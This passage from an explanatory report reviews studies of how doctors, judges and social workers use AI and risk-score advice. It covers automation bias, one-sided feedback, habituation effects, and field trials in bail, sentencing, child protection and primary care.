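The size of that difference also depends on the comparison group. Physicians without reference materials solved 22% of the 304 journal cases, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The system therefore led physicians without references by 61 percentage points and those with them by 47. In practice, specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, but the study did not include them (IT之家, *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, 2026).

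The same-errors premise is more plausible for the emergency cases than for the journal cases, which are far harder than those most doctors see. IT之家 reports that the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, an archive of American hospital records. The archive contains results only for tests that somebody ordered at the time. If the AI or a physician requests a different test, the simulation has to generate a fictitious result or reject the request. A recorded diagnosis can also be wrong, in which case the label would not match the patient's actual condition.

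A diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient already has, so accuracy is a sensible score for diagnosis alone. But patients benefit only if a better diagnosis leads to better care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) says that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. If the system's advice led doctors to treat 100 more patients in every 1,000, that could prevent 30 harms, 10 or none.

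Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to 박. If the researchers randomly assign which doctors see the advice and then track the patients' health, they can measure the effect of the advice on outcomes directly. They would not need to know how many decisions the advice changed or what each change did.

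## Whether people use advice the same way outside the laboratory

A hospital that relies on a laboratory result assumes that its doctors will respond to advice as the participants did. This assumption can fail even if no decision can change the outcome, because doctors do a different task from the participants, have different training, face higher stakes and may use the same tool for years. When decisions do change the outcome, the assumption can also fail because people are limited in what they can learn from experience about when the advice is wrong.

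### Predicting the AI's answer and deciding with its help

Researchers who want to know whether an explanation is useful often ask people to predict what the AI will answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this shortcut in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and the same question, which was whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI explained its answers either by showing four photographs of meals it treated as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

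In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made the decisions themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI with example photographs more | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the AI with example photographs | 62% | 37% |
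| Accuracy when the AI erred, with example photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People who made real choices about the meals preferred the ingredient lists, but they followed the AI's errors less often with the photographs. When the AI was right, accuracy was similar with both (78% with photographs and 81% with lists). The prediction experiment showed no difference in accuracy, and a designer who ran only that experiment would have expected users to prefer the photographs. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

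They suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can ignore it. In a small follow-up that supports this, eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while talking through their reasoning. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as most people in the prediction experiment had. Talking aloud seems to have made them pay more attention to the explanations, so asking people to think aloud, a common research method, may change how they use advice.

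The fat content of the meals was the same in every version of the study, and participants' answers could not affect it. The results differed because participants were doing different things with the AI. A court should therefore be wary of any study in which participants predict a risk score's output, even if the cases involve real defendants.

### Trips today and trips in two weeks

*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) kept the kind of decision the same and varied how much people knew. The researchers asked 258 online participants to choose the route that would take the least time and money. Half planned a trip for now and saw exact figures for things such as traffic. The other half planned a trip for two weeks later and saw ranges or probabilities instead. The researchers call these diagnostic and prognostic tasks, respectively. Each participant planned three trips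 and chose a route before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, which was wrong for one trip.

Salimzadeh's doctoral thesis, *Living in the Age of AI* (2024), gives the full results.

| | Trip now | Trip in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's route after first disagreeing | 22% | 31% |
| Final choice matched the AI's | 60% | 54% |
| Adopted right advice after starting wrong | 27% | 38% |
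| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 50% | 40% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 60% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for keeping a right answer. The AI alone was right 67% of the time, so people with exact figures did better than it and people with uncertain figures did worse.

Salimzadeh concludes that uncertainty makes people rely more on AI. People who first disagreed with the AI did switch to its answer more often when planning the later, more uncertain trip. But final choices for that trip matched the AI's less often, because more people disagreed with it at first. The averages imply that first answers differed from the AI's for about half of the present trips and two thirds of the later ones.

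The number of facts to consider mattered even more. Participants' final accuracy was 79% with four facts about the trip and 58% with eight. The share who kept a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong fell from 64% to 34%. Questionnaires showed no effect of either uncertainty or complexity on trust in the AI, although both changed what people did. An institution that only surveyed its staff about trust could miss such a change in behavior.

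These findings are relevant to courts and hospitals, where decisions involve many facts and much uncertainty. But in a prognostic task, the decision does not always affect the predicted outcome. In the trip experiment, participants picked a route for a trip two weeks away, and their choice could not change the weather that day. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on how people use advice when their own choice can change the outcome.

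### Professionals and online participants

Most experiments recruit novices, who may lean on advice because they know little about the subject. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* shows that professionals can be misled too. Its participants were 259 clinicians from nine American states, nearly all working in hospital medicine. They read cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions for each case.

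Every clinician treated three patients on paper without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. The other 134 used a version that withheld predictions likely to be wrong and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could make the AI withhold every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was likely to be wrong.

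| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. Accuracy fell by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training. More training may therefore reduce over-reliance without removing it.

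Developers often estimate how well such a tool will work by combining the AI's existing results where it is confident with unaided clinicians' results where it is not. This assumes that clinicians who see the message "the model defers to you" act like clinicians without an AI. In the experiment, clinicians who saw that message left more conditions untreated, even though they had first confirmed that it gave no information about the patient. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more thought to the conditions with a visible prediction.

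The increase in untreated conditions was 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, and 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences for significance. The experienced users were also more likely to be older, male and physicians, so their experience may not explain the difference. If it does, a test on first-time users will overstate the harm in a hospital that has had such a tool for years.

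Professionals can also make too little use of advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Information about the patient that the AI lacked did improve their performance. This is compatible with the clinicians' over-reliance on wrong predictions, because a doctor can give advice too little weight overall and still follow it in some cases where it is wrong.

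Novices underuse advice too. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, most online participants remained less accurate than the AI that advised them. Comparing them with the radiologists cannot isolate the effect of expertise, because the tasks, the AI systems and how the advice was presented all differed. Isolating it requires both groups to do the same task. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) gave AI forecasts of Alzheimer's disease to 37 lay people and 10 experts, and found that the effects of showing the AI's uncertainty depended on expertise, though ten experts are too few to estimate the difference well.

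### Stakes

Participants in these studies had little to lose. A right answer about a trip earned 20 pence, and the clinicians received a $50 gift card for finishing, regardless of how well they treated the hypothetical patients. Larger payments would raise the stakes for participants but wouldn't put anyone else at risk. A doctor responsible for a real patient might check the advice more carefully, or might follow it to avoid being blamed for overruling a tool that turned out to be right. Laboratory results alone can't show which response is more common.

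Some researchers vary the stakes by changing the scenario. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine that they were patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. Each participant watched a video of a technician who worked alone, asked an AI for help or had an AI monitoring the scan. The researchers compared their ratings with those from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising, where an uncorrected mistake would matter less.

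A mistake by the human expert lowered ratings of that expert by broadly similar amounts in academic advising and in the higher-stakes medical study. How the AI became involved had a less consistent effect. In the medical study, people rated the technician's expertise highest when the AI monitored the scan automatically, a different pattern from academic advising. However, the participants were rating somebody else's use of AI, and nobody's health depended on their answers. The medical study also used a video instead of an interactive task, so the stakes were not the only difference between the studies.

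### Learning only from released defendants

In 1978, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth explained how experience can make people confident in poor judgement. An employer sees how the people it hires perform, but not how the people it rejects would have performed. If most applicants are good, most of those hired will do well even if the employer chooses no better than chance.

The same can happen to a judge. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend if released, and a judge releases 500 of them by coin toss. About 300 of those released stay out of trouble, so the judge sees a success rate of 60%. But about 300 of the 500 detained would have stayed out of trouble too. If the right decision is to detain only those who would reoffend, the judge was right in only about 50% of all cases.

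One-sided feedback can distort trust in an AI in a more complicated way. Suppose the AI advises releasing 600 defendants, of whom 120 would reoffend if released, and detaining 400, of whom 200 would. The judge usually follows the advice but has some skill at spotting its mistakes. The judge detains 100 of the 600, of whom 60 would have reoffended, and releases 100 of the 400, of whom 20 reoffend.

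| AI's advice | Cases | Released by the judge | Advice right among those released | Advice right among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 600 | 500 | 440 (88%) | 480 (80%) |
| Detain | 400 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 200 (50%) |

The judge sees outcomes only for defendants who are released. Among them, advice to release is right 88% of the time and advice to detain 20% of the time, but the true figures are 80% and 50%. Advice to release looks better than it is because the judge detained half of the defendants the AI was wrong to recommend releasing, so no one learned what they would have done. Advice to detain looks worse than it is because the judge overruled it only for defendants who seemed safe. If the judge had overruled the AI at random, both observed figures would on average have been correct, so the distortion comes from the judge's skill, as it does with selective labels.

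Judges can discover some of their mistaken beliefs about the AI's advice by acting on them. A judge who believes the 20% figure may start releasing the other 300 defendants whom the AI advises detaining. Of these, 180 would reoffend, and the judge would learn that the advice was better than it had seemed. But a judge who trusts every recommendation to detain will jail all 400 and see no outcomes. That judge could go years without learning that half of them would not have reoffended. Unwarranted distrust of advice to release can also last, because a judge who detains those defendants anyway never sees that most would have behaved well.

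*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* presents a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine and finds out whether it was right only if they decide to act, as when a doctor orders a biopsy. Under some conditions, the person never settles whether the machine is better than they are, and regularly overrules it without ever ignoring it completely. The person may also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better. These errors can persist however many cases the person sees, but the model does not show how often real doctors or judges make them.

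Treatment can distort what people learn even when they see every outcome. If doctors save most of the patients a model flags, as in the earlier hospital example, they may mistake the survivors for false alarms and start ignoring the model's warnings.

Experiments show that feedback affects how people use advice. Participants in Kovach and colleagues' experiment never learned the true ages, and as a group they showed no sign of learning over 160 rounds. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that showing people outcomes affected their trust more than making the model easier to interpret did. In the recent experiments with language models, people who saw the right answer after each trial adjusted to the model's reliability, though not completely.

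A judge's situation differs from both designs because the judge sees only some outcomes, and the judge's own decisions determine which ones. An experimenter could imitate this with plates of food by revealing the true carbohydrate content only when the participant accepts the AI's answer. Comparing these participants with others who saw the true content of every plate, or of none, would measure the effect of selective feedback.

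Delayed feedback is a less serious problem than missing feedback. *Shades of Uncertainty* notes that forecasts of Alzheimer's disease reach months or years ahead, so doctors cannot quickly adjust their trust in them. But a clinic that keeps good records can eventually compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Four effects of repeated use

Even with perfect feedback, people may use a tool differently on the hundredth case than on the first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate these changes. In an invented example, all four effects can be calculated from how often doctors make the right decision on their hundredth case.

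| Advice received by the doctor | Right decisions on case 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| On case 100 only | 80% |
| On every case up to and including case 100 | 74% |
| On cases 1 to 99, but not on case 100 | 66% |

The immediate effect compares getting advice for the first time with never having had it: 80% − 70% = +10 points. The habituation effect compares having had advice all along with getting it for the first time: 74% − 80% = −6 points. The global effect compares always having advice with never having it: 74% − 70% = +4 points. The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the advice with doctors who never had it: 66% − 70% = −4 points.

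The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the result for first-time users cancels out:

(first time − never) + (always − first time) = always − never

In this example, 10 − 6 = 4. The doctors have become careless with the advice, and more than half of its initial benefit is gone.

Many laboratory experiments last less than an hour, so they measure something close to the immediate effect. A hospital that keeps a tool for years gets the global effect, which can also be better than the immediate one. If a tool initially lowers accuracy by 5 points because doctors find it confusing, but habituation adds 12 points, its global effect is a gain of 7 points, and a short experiment would lead the hospital to reject a useful tool.

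The trade magazine The Pathologist describes growing evidence from radiology, colonoscopy and pathology that repeated reliance on AI can erode clinicians' own skills. Such a loss would matter when a tool breaks down or a hospital withdraws it.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 of the 274 (18.6%) addressed in some way how behaviour can change with repeated use. They propose a design in which some doctors always have advice, some never do, some start at different times and others stop at different times. These groups provide all four rows of the table, but the estimates are less precise because each comparison uses only some of the doctors.

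The effects are defined by what happens to patients, not by how many decisions are right. A study of archived cases could therefore show doctors' choices shifting over time, but it could not measure these effects.

### Why randomising case by case can mislead

Many trials assign advice by case, so the same person sees it for only some cases. In the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. This design controls for differences between judges, but it assumes that seeing a score in one case does not affect the decision in the next.

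Suppose a trial gives each doctor in the example advice on a random half of the cases. By case 100, these doctors have had half as much exposure to advice as those who always get it. If their accuracy is therefore halfway between the corresponding rows of the table, they are right in 77% of cases with advice (between 80% and 74%) and 68% of cases without it (between 70% and 66%). The measured benefit will be 9 points, although giving the tool to everyone for every case would raise accuracy by only 4. The trial overstates the benefit partly because advice on earlier cases has weakened the doctors' unaided judgement, which lowers their accuracy in the cases without advice.

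*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes three ways earlier cases might affect a judge's willingness to follow an AI. Each can make a trial's result differ from the AI's effect when fully in use.

Judges may take a score seriously only if they see it often. People like to treat similar cases consistently, so a judge who has no score in half of the cases may ignore it in the rest. In a simple model of this, the judge follows the score only after seeing it in more than a fixed share of past cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the judge scores in every second case will find no effect, even though the same judge would follow every score if the court used them in all cases.

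Limited capacity works in the opposite direction. A judge may be able to act on only so many warnings, and respond less as they accumulate. Suppose the AI marks 20% of defendants as high risk, and the judge's chance of following advice that he or she disagrees with is

90% − 2 × share of past cases with a visible warning

In a trial that shows scores for half of the cases, the judge sees warnings in about 10% of cases and follows them 70% of the time. When every case has a score, the judge sees warnings in 20% of cases and follows them only 50% of the time. The trial therefore overstates how much the tool will change decisions.

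Trust can also fall as people see the AI make mistakes. A judge who sees advice in half of the cases sees about half as many mistakes, so trust may fall further once the court uses the tool in every case.

A court cannot correct a trial's result without knowing which of these processes is strongest. They may all operate at once, and some could cancel each other out. Wang and Baiocchi report that Imai and colleagues, who ran the Dane County trial, tested whether one case affected the next and found no effect, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect one.

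One solution is to randomise judges instead of cases, so that some always see scores and others never do. This can measure the global effect, but it requires many judges and cannot separate the immediate part of that effect from the part due to habituation.

### Which of these failures depend on the target

Most of these failures could happen when people use AI advice to estimate the nutrients in a meal. A dietitian may respond to a nutrition app differently from a novice, and either may pay less attention to it after a year. The stakes can also be high. People with diabetes who use a meal's carbohydrate content to choose an insulin dose can come to serious harm if the figure is wrong, although their decisions don't change what is in the meal. Researchers can therefore study professionals, high stakes and long use in tasks where they can check every answer.

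Missing feedback is different because it follows from the decision itself. It can also change the effects of repeated use. In Raji and Liu's models, exposure and limited capacity can affect judges who never learn how a case turned out, so they could work the same way with meals as with defendants. But their model of falling trust assumes that the judge sees outcomes and recognises the AI's mistakes. In the example with 1,000 defendants, the judge sees only 60 of the 120 mistakes in the AI's advice to release. People in a long experiment with full feedback might gradually learn when to trust the AI, while judges using the same tool for just as long would not.

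A court could try to make up for missing feedback by telling judges how often the advice is wrong, as estimated from the cases of more lenient colleagues, but this may do little by itself. In the age-guessing experiment, telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was made no significant difference to their final accuracy.

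## What field trials found

Laboratory experiments cannot show what happens when judges, caseworkers and doctors use AI advice to make decisions that affect people's futures. Some courts and agencies have tested this by randomly choosing the cases in which staff see a score. Elsewhere, economists have used natural experiments, in which a new rule or a cut-off happens to treat similar cases differently.

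### Bail in the laboratory

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 Americans recruited online to read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimate the chance that each, if released before trial, would miss a court date or be rearrested. The defendants came from archives and had all been released, so their outcomes were on record. A randomly chosen 304 participants also saw a model's estimate, while the other 250 saw only the profiles.

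Participants earned more the closer their estimates were to the outcome. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% earned 0.91 if the defendant kept to the terms and 0.51 if not.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
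| False positive rate (threshold of 50%) | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

Showing people the score closed about 59% of the gap in reward between unaided people and the model. Of the participants who saw the score, 24% predicted better than it did and 64% did worse. More confident participants tended to be less accurate. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants.

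*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, reports a larger experiment that tested five ways of presenting a score. In the bail task, which had 1,156 participants, four of the five made people more accurate than those with no score. Accuracy was highest when participants made an estimate, saw the score and then revised. The exception was showing them the true outcome after every case, which judges never get. None of the five led people to rely more on the score when it was more accurate.

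The model's advice could have helped participants only a little. About 32% of the defendants in the second experiment had broken the terms of release, so a participant who ignored the profiles and answered 30% every time would have earned about 0.78 per case. The model's predictions earned 0.80, and participants averaged 0.77 across all conditions.

A court that relied on these experiments would expect a risk score to improve its judges' predictions somewhat, but to do better without the judges.

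### A trial with one judge in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The same judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases and decided the rest without it. The table is calculated from the paper's counts for 1,891 first arrests.

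| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended a signature | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the judge saw the score, agreement with its recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points, but how often the judge required cash bail hardly changed. The judge became more willing to require cash bail when the score recommended it and less willing when it did not, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

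Agreement does not show whether the decisions improved, so Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A false positive is a defendant who had to post cash bail but would not have been rearrested after release on a signature. A false negative is a defendant who was released on a signature and then rearrested.

### How the difference in errors can be known

Because of selective labels, researchers can't observe how defendants who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature bond. They therefore can't calculate the judge's error rate in either half of the trial, but they can calculate the difference between the two rates.

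Let N be the share of defendants who would not be rearrested if released on a signature. Releasing such a defendant is a true negative and requiring cash bail is a false positive, so true negatives and false positives add up to N. Random assignment makes N the same in both halves, apart from chance, so if true negatives fall, false positives rise by the same amount. The following figures are invented.

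| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no rearrest (true negatives) | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| Released, rearrested (false negatives) | 15% | 14% | −1 |
| Cash bail | 25% | 28% | +3 |
| False positives | N − 60% | N − 58% | +2 |
| All errors | N − 45% | N − 44% | +1 |

N could be from 60% to 85%, so the judge's error rate without the score could be from 15% to 40%. Whatever N is, the score raises the error rate by one percentage point.

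Whether that result is worse depends on how much each error matters. If a false positive is w times as bad as a false negative, the score changes the total loss by 2w − 1 points. A court that thinks needless cash bail is less than half as bad as a missed offence would prefer the decisions made with the score.

The argument assumes full mediation, meaning that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. To protect this assumption, defendants were not told whether the judge had seen a score. The argument also assumes that a score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others, and the researchers used only first arrests to make that more plausible.

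However, the method counts cash bail as correct for any defendant who would have been rearrested after release on a signature, even one who pays the bail, leaves jail and commits the same offence. It therefore measures how well the judge identifies risky defendants, but not how much crime the decisions prevent.

### What the Wisconsin trial found

The score did not significantly change either kind of error in predicting new crimes, overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, but the trial had little chance of detecting a benefit. If the score only moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of decisions, so it could have reduced errors by at most 5.6 points, even if every change was right. The margin of error on the difference, roughly calculated from the number of cases, is about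 seven points either way. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the score helped, but it can't rule out a small gain.

The researchers also compared the judge with the score alone, although the score never made a decision by itself. They knew the score's recommendation for every case and lacked the outcome only where the judge required cash bail, so they calculated the best and worst results the score could have had. Even at best, the score would have produced more false positives than the judge. They found no clear difference in false negatives.

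According to the paper's abstract, replacing the judge with the score gives worse performance, but the judge was clearly better only if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, the data do not show which was better. Llama 3, an older language model given the same information, also recommended cash bail too readily.

This appears to reverse the laboratory result, in which the model had fewer false positives than people. The judge in Wisconsin may have been better informed than the online participants. The cut-offs also differed. Green and Chen counted a prediction as positive at a threshold of 50%, while the formula in Dane County recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, compared with the judge's 25%. A stricter cut-off produces more false positives even if the score is good. The county's formula could therefore explain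 much of the reversal, though the trial did not test other cut-offs.

The results come from one judge in one county and cover about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final results.

### Judges who overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion about human discretion in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied many judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and often overrule it. They compared each judge's rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, with the rate that would have resulted from using the score to release the same share of defendants. They estimated the missing outcomes by extending trends across judges, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

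Angelova and colleagues found that overruling the score raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overruled the score, 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule.

This finding agrees with the laboratory studies, where most people who saw a score also predicted less well than the score did. It doesn't necessarily contradict the Wisconsin trial. A strict cut-off may have made the score look bad in Dane County, and holding the release rate fixed removes that effect. The Dane County judge might also belong to the skilled minority, but there is no way to tell because the trial had only one judge.

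The skilled judges in the city seem to have made better use of information the score lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Green and Chen's participants saw only a short profile, so their experiments could not have revealed either the skill or this kind of mistake.

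Public pressure also changes how judges use the score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, which a study measuring only reliance would have missed.

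### Recommendations as protection from blame

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them if something goes wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated this effect from the effect of the prediction. Judges in Kentucky could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it did not change how it calculated risk.

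Lenient decisions for those defendants rose by about 50%. Part of the increase occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom judges could easily have identified as low risk without a model.

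Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if the defendant is later rearrested. Online participants face no such blame, so laboratory studies could underestimate how far judges will follow official recommendations, particularly recommendations to release.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's experience shows that a risk score can change decisions substantially without an apparent gain in safety. In the early 2000s, its courts began using a score in sentencing for nonviolent felonies, to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just above and below the cut-off. Those whose scores barely qualified them for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.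 Even so, judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people for whom the score recommended one.

Higher-risk offenders received longer sentences and lower-risk offenders shorter ones, but total incarceration did not change. If the courts had become better at locking up the people most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

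Age is part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the score rates them as riskier, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had fully complied. An experimenter who evaluated these judges against rearrest would count much of their leniency as under-reliance on the score. Judges also appeared to use the score less over the years, which a short experiment would miss.

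Stevenson and Doleac considered whether prison makes high-risk people more likely to offend, which could have cancelled out the benefit. They found that incarceration instead reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. But even a purpose-built model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, so better use of the score might have brought only modest gains.

### A child protection trial in Colorado

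The clearest benefit in a public agency comes from a trial in which showing staff a risk score did not bring their decisions closer to it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, worked with a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and choose about 30%. A model scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years, mainly using the family's history with the agency. It did not use the new allegation, which the team heard in full.

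For 17 months, the researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores available to social workers or hidden from them. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. A household kept its assignment if somebody reported it again, which allowed the researchers to follow each child's later hospital visits. Social workers could ignore the score, but their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

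The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, reports that hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. A January 2025 draft by Grimon and Mills put the fall at 29%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The share of children with extremely high values on this index fell by 60%, from 1.5% to about 0.6%.

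These results are encouraging but not conclusive. If the score had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 7% of the time for injuries and about 5% of the time for the index. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them or the test for extreme values. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry also lists repeat reports and removals from home among the planned outcomes. Neither changed significantly, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

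### Why a measure of reliance would have missed the benefit

The score did not change the share of children whom the teams investigated, and the teams did not become more likely to investigate children with high scores. Before the trial, an evaluator might have thought that either result would prove the tool useless.

The score changed which children the teams chose to investigate. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the score had been available. Random assignment made the two groups of families alike at the start, so the teams must have become better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries in 11% of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% when it was not.

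For example, suppose a county receives reports about 1,000 children and 100 of them are in danger. The model gives 200 children a high score.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring children investigated | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Other children investigated | 240 of 800 | 240 of 800 |
| Decisions that match the score | 620 | 620 |
| Children in danger investigated | 30 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
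| Children in danger not investigated | 70 | 56 |

No measure of agreement changes, but 14 more children in danger receive a visit. The whole benefit comes from the covariance term in the formula linking decisions to outcomes.

Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising the family's past, so the team could concentrate on what was new. When the score was available, discussion notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention who else lived in the household or had custody, and about 4 points more likely to mention timing, such as whether a concern was recent. Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The trial can't show whether the score itself mattered or whether any reminder to consider the family's history would have worked.

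Social workers may also have considered whom an investigation would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have achieved little. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating by score alone would probably have done worse than letting the teams decide with the score's help.

The score may also have reduced racial disparities. Teams without the score investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children. Differences in harm between groups also fell, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and an earlier draft overstated the evidence for it because of a software problem.

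The house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues is the best laboratory match for the Colorado trial. Its participants made good use of facts the model lacked, and the Colorado teams had the same kind of advantage because they knew the allegation and knew that the model did not include it. Green and Chen's archived bail task is closer in subject, but its participants had almost nothing to add to the model.

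### Schools and job centres

The evidence from education is less clear. In 2012, Georgia State University began using student records to alert advisers when a student seemed to be off track to graduate. Graduation rates rose, but the university also hired dozens more advisers. The improvement may be due to the alerts, the extra advisers or both.

Wisconsin has given schools a dropout risk score for each pupil for over a decade. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores ranked pupils accurately. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data could not rule out that it had no effect.

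*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a Swiss experiment with software that predicted how an unemployed person would fare under each available programme and recommended the best one. Caseworkers need this comparison of potential outcomes to choose a programme, and most risk scores do not provide it. The researchers randomly chose which caseworkers would have the software. Those who had it largely ignored it, so it could do little for their clients.

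### Patients and personal advice

Medical trials have also found better decisions without clearly better outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups.

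The corrections may still have helped some patients. Many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so a benefit to a few patients would be hard to see in the average. Doctors' ratings of errors can detect a smaller change, but they don't show how many patients benefited.

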